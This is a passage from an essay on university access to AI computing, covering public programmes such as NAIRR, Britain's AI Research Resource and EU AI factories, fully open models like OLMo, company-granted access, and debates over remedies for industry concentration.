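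The danger of misuse does not justify hiding how much energy a training run used, how large the dataset was, or that a company's model did worse than a competitor's. Secrecy does not remove the danger either. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told 许悦 that AI research can speed up the development of models with serious social and security risks whether or not companies publish it.

A delay, such as DeepMind's six months, gives the company a head start but still lets everyone else read the paper eventually. The harm depends on how quickly others would have found the same idea. AI moves fast enough that after six months, some papers may describe techniques that rivals have already rediscovered or replaced. For work that keeps its value longer, such as a theoretical result or a study of a model's faults, a delay does less harm than permanent secrecy.

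Permanent secrecy does the most harm when the company has no use for an idea. Albergotti gives the example of RISC, a simplified design for computer processors. IBM conceived it in 1975 but set it aside, seeing no business purpose. Five years later, researchers at Berkeley learned of the design and spent years developing it with government money. Processors based on it now run in practically every smartphone.

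## Programmes that give universities computing power, models and data

Governments have started to build public computing services for researchers, which Ahmed and Wahed called for in 2020. These programmes also test their diagnosis that a lack of compute keeps universities out of some AI research. If it does, supplying compute should let universities do more of that research, though the effect should be smaller if researchers are right to rank people and data above compute. The evidence so far, mostly user counts and surveys, suggests that quite modest amounts of computing time let university groups do work that most could not otherwise afford, but no public programme comes close to the resources of a leading company.

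### The United States

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university science, started the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. Researchers apply for a share of computing time, data, models and software contributed by federal agencies, universities and companies, rather than for time on one large machine built by NSF. The companies include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Government Executive (2026), and NSF counts more than 25 private partners.

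The pilot would have ended in January 2026, but NSF is turning it into a permanent service. Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* that NSF has awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years. The centre will work with the Texas Advanced Computing Center to run a single national portal and provide training and support. The award pays for coordination, while the processors come from other budgets and from companies. A federal task force had proposed $2.6 billion over six years for the whole resource, or about $430 million a year. OpenAI reportedly spent 37 times that annual amount on cloud computing in 2025.

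In October 2026 Georgia Tech opened its Nexus supercomputer, built with NSF support, to researchers across the country (Georgia Tech, 2026). NSF has also announced $100 million for state and regional computing hubs.

In its first two and a half years, the NAIRR pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states. *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, a blog post by the company Granted AI, points out that this is a small fraction of the researchers NSF funds. The count also doesn't show how the pilot divided its computing time. Earlier national systems mostly served the most research-intensive universities, and the pilot could still have had a similar imbalance with a project in every state.

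The same blog post puts NAIRR's combined capacity at about 3.77 exaflops, or 3.77 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, and attributes the figure to NSF. That equals the capacity of roughly 3,800 H100 GPUs if it refers to the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, and many more if it refers to the more precise arithmetic used in scientific simulations.

NSF says that much of the work would have been difficult or impossible without the pilot. This is the funder's own judgement, and a stronger test would compare successful applicants with similar researchers whom the pilot turned down.

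Preston Smith, who runs Purdue University's advanced computing centre, distinguishes experienced users of large machines from scientists who are new to AI. Government Technology reports that a shortage of GPUs limits both groups and that newcomers often don't know which resource to try first. Free processors therefore help newcomers only if someone explains how to use them.

### Britain

The British government has bought dedicated machines for its AI Research Resource (AIRR). Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, and Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, has 1,024 Intel GPUs. *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, an official guide, puts the government's investment in the two at about £350 million by 2030. The government has promised at least another £1 billion to make AIRR twenty times as large by 2030. Cambridge has since added Zenith, which it built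 with the American firms AMD and Dell.

Researchers pay nothing, and the size of an award depends on the route. The Gateway route gives first-time users up to 10,000 GPU-hours, which they must use within three months. Small firms can apply for up to 20,000 hours through another route. The largest awards of 2026 came from the *AI open access call*, which offered a total of 8 million hours on Isambard-AI, with between 50,000 and 1.4 million for each project. None of these awards includes money, so a university still has to pay the people who use the machine.

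The open access call asked applicants to review one another's proposals. Officials sorted the proposals into three tiers and used a partial lottery to choose among strong ones when there was not enough computing time for all of them. The lottery may help less famous departments, since reputation cannot influence a random draw. But applicants also had to show previous use of GPUs, which favours groups that already have them.

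The call gave priority to medical research, fusion energy, materials science, engineering biology, quantum technology and AI for scientific discovery. Work on new algorithms could fit under the last heading, but a study of how hiring software treats applicants would fit less easily. The government can also pause a project to make room for urgent national work. Public compute therefore reduces companies' influence over research topics partly by giving governments more influence over them.

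The consultancy London Economics published an early evaluation of the UK's AI Research Resource in November 2026. According to *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026), the evaluation found that universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 institutions. Most users surveyed said that the benefits outweighed the effort of getting access, and about two-fifths said that using the resource had led to new products, services or other innovations. Capacity met demand during the period studied, but London Economics saw early signs that demand would exceed it.

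People who received free computing time have little reason to say it was useless, and the survey can't show what they would have done without it. A companion study estimates that Britain's public spending on AI computing will return six pounds for every pound. That estimate covers the whole economy, so it is weak evidence of whether universities have regained ground in AI research.

Another report for the government, by the consultancy Technopolis, estimates current demand at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year and forecasts 1.1 trillion by 2031. It also estimates that national programmes meet about 15 per cent of Britain's demand for advanced computing. These figures are hard to reconcile, because 15 per cent of 33 billion is about 5 billion hours, roughly a hundred times what Isambard-AI could deliver in a year. Technopolis also notes that its survey probably gives too much weight to current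 users of national facilities, so its estimate that those facilities supply just under a third of academics' computing may be too high.

### Isambard-AI compared with OpenAI's chips

A GH200 combines an ordinary processor with a GPU of the same generation as the H100, so counting each one as an H100 is reasonable. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The ratio is

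1,740,000 ÷ 5,448 ≈ 319

so OpenAI's chips could do a year of Isambard-AI's work in a little over 27 hours. Twenty machines the size of Isambard-AI would have about 109,000 chips, a sixteenth of what OpenAI already had.

That comparison shows how far Britain is from competing with OpenAI, which few academics want to do. The table below converts awards and training runs into chip-hours to give a better idea of what the awards make possible.

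| Use | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Training Pythia-1B, on older A100 chips | 4,600 |
| Largest Gateway award | 10,000 |
| Largest open access award | 1.4 million |
| Training Olmo 3, with 32 billion parameters | about 1.4 million |
| All awards in the 2026 open access call | 8 million |
| Isambard-AI running for a year | 48 million |
| A run at Anthropic's stated upper limit for most 2026 Claude models | 56–83 million |
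| OpenAI's late-2025 chips running for a year | 15 billion |

The smallest award, Gateway, would cover training Pythia-1B twice. For the typical group in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, 10,000 hours would be a substantial increase in computing time. The largest award would be enough to train a model like Olmo 3, but a run at Anthropic's upper limit would occupy all of Isambard-AI for 14 to 21 months. Public computing has made the controlled experiments that explain models easier for universities to run, but it has left training at the frontier to companies.

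### The European Union

The European Union calls its public AI supercomputers and their support staff "AI factories". The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which buys Europe's public supercomputers, lists 19 of them and 13 smaller partner sites in *AI Factories*. According to slides by the EU's space agency, EUSPA (2026), the largest should have around 25,000 advanced processors each, and total investment in the factories and the underlying supercomputers is about €10 billion for 2021–27.

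The factories favour small companies. LUMI's *Access calls for AI Factories*, from a supercomputing centre in Finland, describes three levels of access, all free to small AI firms:

- a "playground" for beginners, with access within two working days;
- a "fast lane" of up to 50,000 GPU-hours, with approval within four;
- large-scale access above that, with fixed application dates.

Scientists apply through a separate track, and EuroHPC JU warns that high demand may limit what is available to them. Helping small firms may reduce concentration in industry, but it also gives universities more competitors for the same machines. The factories have been opening gradually during 2026, so it is too early to judge their effects.

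In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven much larger "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 chips each. The planned cost is about €30 billion, two-thirds of it from private investors (Stan, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, 2026). Only about €1 billion was committed at the time, and the chips will be American. The sites should start work by mid-2028 (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). Seven sites of the minimum size would have 700,000 chips in total. Newer chips are faster than H100s, but OpenAI and its rivals will also have grown by then.

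Universities should gain access to the gigafactories through RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. The European Commission will spend €600 million from its research budget on reserved time there, according to its *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe*. At €2 per chip-hour, that would buy 300 million hours, about six years of Isambard-AI's full output. But no gigafactory exists yet, so the largest part of the plan will have no effect for at least another year and a half. Until then, RAISE consists mainly of grants. Science Business' *EU’s AI science plan gets mixed reception* describes €107 million of grant calls as its core, including €75 million to train and attract scientists.

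### Fully open models

Researchers who can't train a large model can study one that someone else has documented completely. The best-known examples are the OLMo language models of the Allen Institute for AI. Since the first version in February 2024, the institute has released the models' weights, training data, training code and snapshots saved during training.

These materials allow research that isn't possible with the weights alone. Researchers who suspect that a model has memorised a test can search the training data for the questions. Outsiders can't do this for the models of the companies that Wan and colleagues scored. Researchers can also use the snapshots to see when in training an ability appeared, and use the data and code to run controlled experiments.

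Olmo 3, from November 2025, has versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The institute estimated that training the larger one kept 1,024 H100s busy for about 56 days. At $2 per hour the cost is

1,024 × 56 × 24 × $2 ≈ $2.75 million

which leaves out salaries and the experiments that came before. A run at Anthropic's upper limit would take 40 to 60 times as many chip-hours. Olmo 3 trails the much larger Grok 4 in mathematics, but it is close enough to commercial systems for many scientific questions. A study of the newest abilities would need a stronger model.

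Several university groups have also trained large models on public machines. In 2022 more than a thousand researchers in the BigScience project released BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters trained on a French public supercomputer. In 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in versions of 8 and 70 billion parameters, along with its data sources and training code. They trained it on Alps, a public machine with more than 10,000 GH200 chips.

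Apertus is one of the clearest signs that access to computing power matters. Few universities elsewhere had that many chips and permission to use thousands of them at once, and few trained models of that size. But the Swiss universities also had specialists who could run such a project, and the national centre had engineers to support them. A country that bought the same machine without hiring such people would probably not get the same result.

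Fully open models can still depend on company funding. In 2025 Nvidia promised the Allen Institute for AI $77 million to build open models for science, alongside $75 million from the NSF. If the support ends, the models will remain part of the commons because anyone can keep the data, code and weights, but new versions would need another sponsor.

### Access that companies grant

Companies also give researchers computing time, credits and access to their models. NSF announced that Voltage Park, a cloud company, contributed one million H100-hours to NAIRR. At $2 an hour, the gift is worth about $2 million. OpenAI's chips could deliver the same amount of computing in about 35 minutes, but it is still substantial for university groups, equal to a hundred of the largest Gateway awards in Britain.

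RAISE also depends partly on gifts. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) lists Nvidia, Google DeepMind, the French AI developer Mistral and the publisher Elsevier among the first to make pledges. Donors choose what to offer, which can include models, computing time, data, software licences and training. They must show sustained support beyond their direct commercial interests, and the Commission will review the scheme every year.

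Some programmes support researchers directly. OpenAI, for example, has offered academics up to $1,000 in credits for sending requests to its models, which lets a small group test thousands of prompts without owning any hardware. But researchers see only the answers, so they can document a bias but can't examine the weights that produce it. OpenAI's terms also forbid using the answers to develop competing models, including one without the bias.

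Free access to a company's model can make new research possible, but the results may be impossible to check if the company withdraws the model. Many academics used OpenAI's Codex, a model that writes computer code, in their experiments because OpenAI offered it free. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex. Researchers protested that nobody would be able to repeat their published experiments, and OpenAI then agreed to keep the model available through its researcher access programme.

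A research group can become dependent on a company without any pressure from it. A group that receives credits for one company's cloud writes its software for that cloud and trains its students on it, so moving elsewhere takes months. When the credits run out, the group has a reason to renew them and to avoid a quarrel with the donor. Widder, West and Whittaker made a similar argument about open models.

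A university's dependence on a company varies with what the company gives. Credits expire, and a company can change or withdraw a model that runs on its own machines, but researchers keep the weights they download. A public supercomputer keeps working if its supplier loses interest, although Isambard-AI, Dawn and Zenith all run on American chips and their replacements probably will too. NAIRR's many partners give it some protection that a university with a single sponsor lacks.

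### Disagreement over remedies

In their Brookings essay, Nur Ahmed and Neil Thompson argue that governments should make sure academics have all the main inputs to AI research. They propose cloud computing for academics and start-ups, support to keep leading researchers in universities, more open immigration, a more diverse workforce and outside audits of companies' systems. Their MIT project receives money from Microsoft, IBM and Accenture as well as public bodies. Most disagreement is about which input deserves priority and whether subsidies address the cause.

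Ahmed and Thompson consider even $2.6 billion for NAIRR modest beside industry's spending. Gelles and colleagues would reply that compute alone may mainly help groups that already have skilled people and data. The British awards are open to that objection because they include no salaries. If governments buy cloud credits, much of the money goes to the companies that own most of the chips. Publicly owned machines avoid this, but they age quickly. Within a year, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the world ranking of supercomputers, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th.

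Ahmed and Thompson point to the Canada Research Chairs, a government programme that helps universities offer selected academics competitive pay. Schneier and Sanders would rather raise the pay of doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, and the career records support their approach. A few well-paid chairs could still be worthwhile if each professor who stays trains many students. Making immigration easier would probably cost less than either policy, and visa problems may already have reduced doctoral enrolment in the United States.

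Ahmed and Thompson also expect a more diverse workforce to study neglected subjects. They cite research that found women scientists were more likely to produce biomedical patents on women's health. That evidence comes from medicine, but it concerns which questions researchers choose to study, and neither processors nor higher salaries would directly change that.

Many research groups can use the same public dataset at once, which is an advantage over public processors. RAISE plans to help scientists find and fill gaps in the data they need. But only companies hold the records of how people use commercial AI systems, so researchers could get access only if the companies agreed or the law required them to share the records.

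Abdalla and Abdalla support a disclosure duty for companies. An audit may need little compute. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru needed only the products and suitable photographs to show that commercial facial-recognition systems made more errors on some groups than others. A law could meet some of the companies' objections to disclosure by giving vetted researchers confidential access, as tax authorities in some countries do with individual records. The British and American computing programmes impose no disclosure duties on the companies that supply them.

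Competition policy would address the companies' size, which subsidies do not. Ahmed and Thompson list monopoly among their concerns, but none of their proposals would make a company smaller or limit what it may own. Regulators could require cloud companies to offer chips to rivals and universities on equal terms, or restrict cloud companies' investments in AI developers. The best argument for these measures is that five companies own most of the world's AI chips. One argument against them is that the leading developers have changed, with OpenAI and Anthropic rising without owning many chips. Lower prices would help universities only if they had money to rent chips.

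Another option is to accept a division of labour, in which companies train the largest models and universities do what companies neglect. Academics already write proportionally more than companies about medicine and misinformation, and theoretical work often doesn't need a large computer. Ahmed and Thompson doubt that this division will last, because basic and applied work overlap so much in AI. They fear that academics who leave frontier research will no longer be able to act as a counterweight to companies.

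The division could work better than they expect if public programmes keep growing. Companies have less reason to publish research explaining why models behave as they do, and an award of a million GPU-hours is enough for much of that research. It would not be enough to study faults that appear only in the largest models, so academics would still need companies' permission to examine those.
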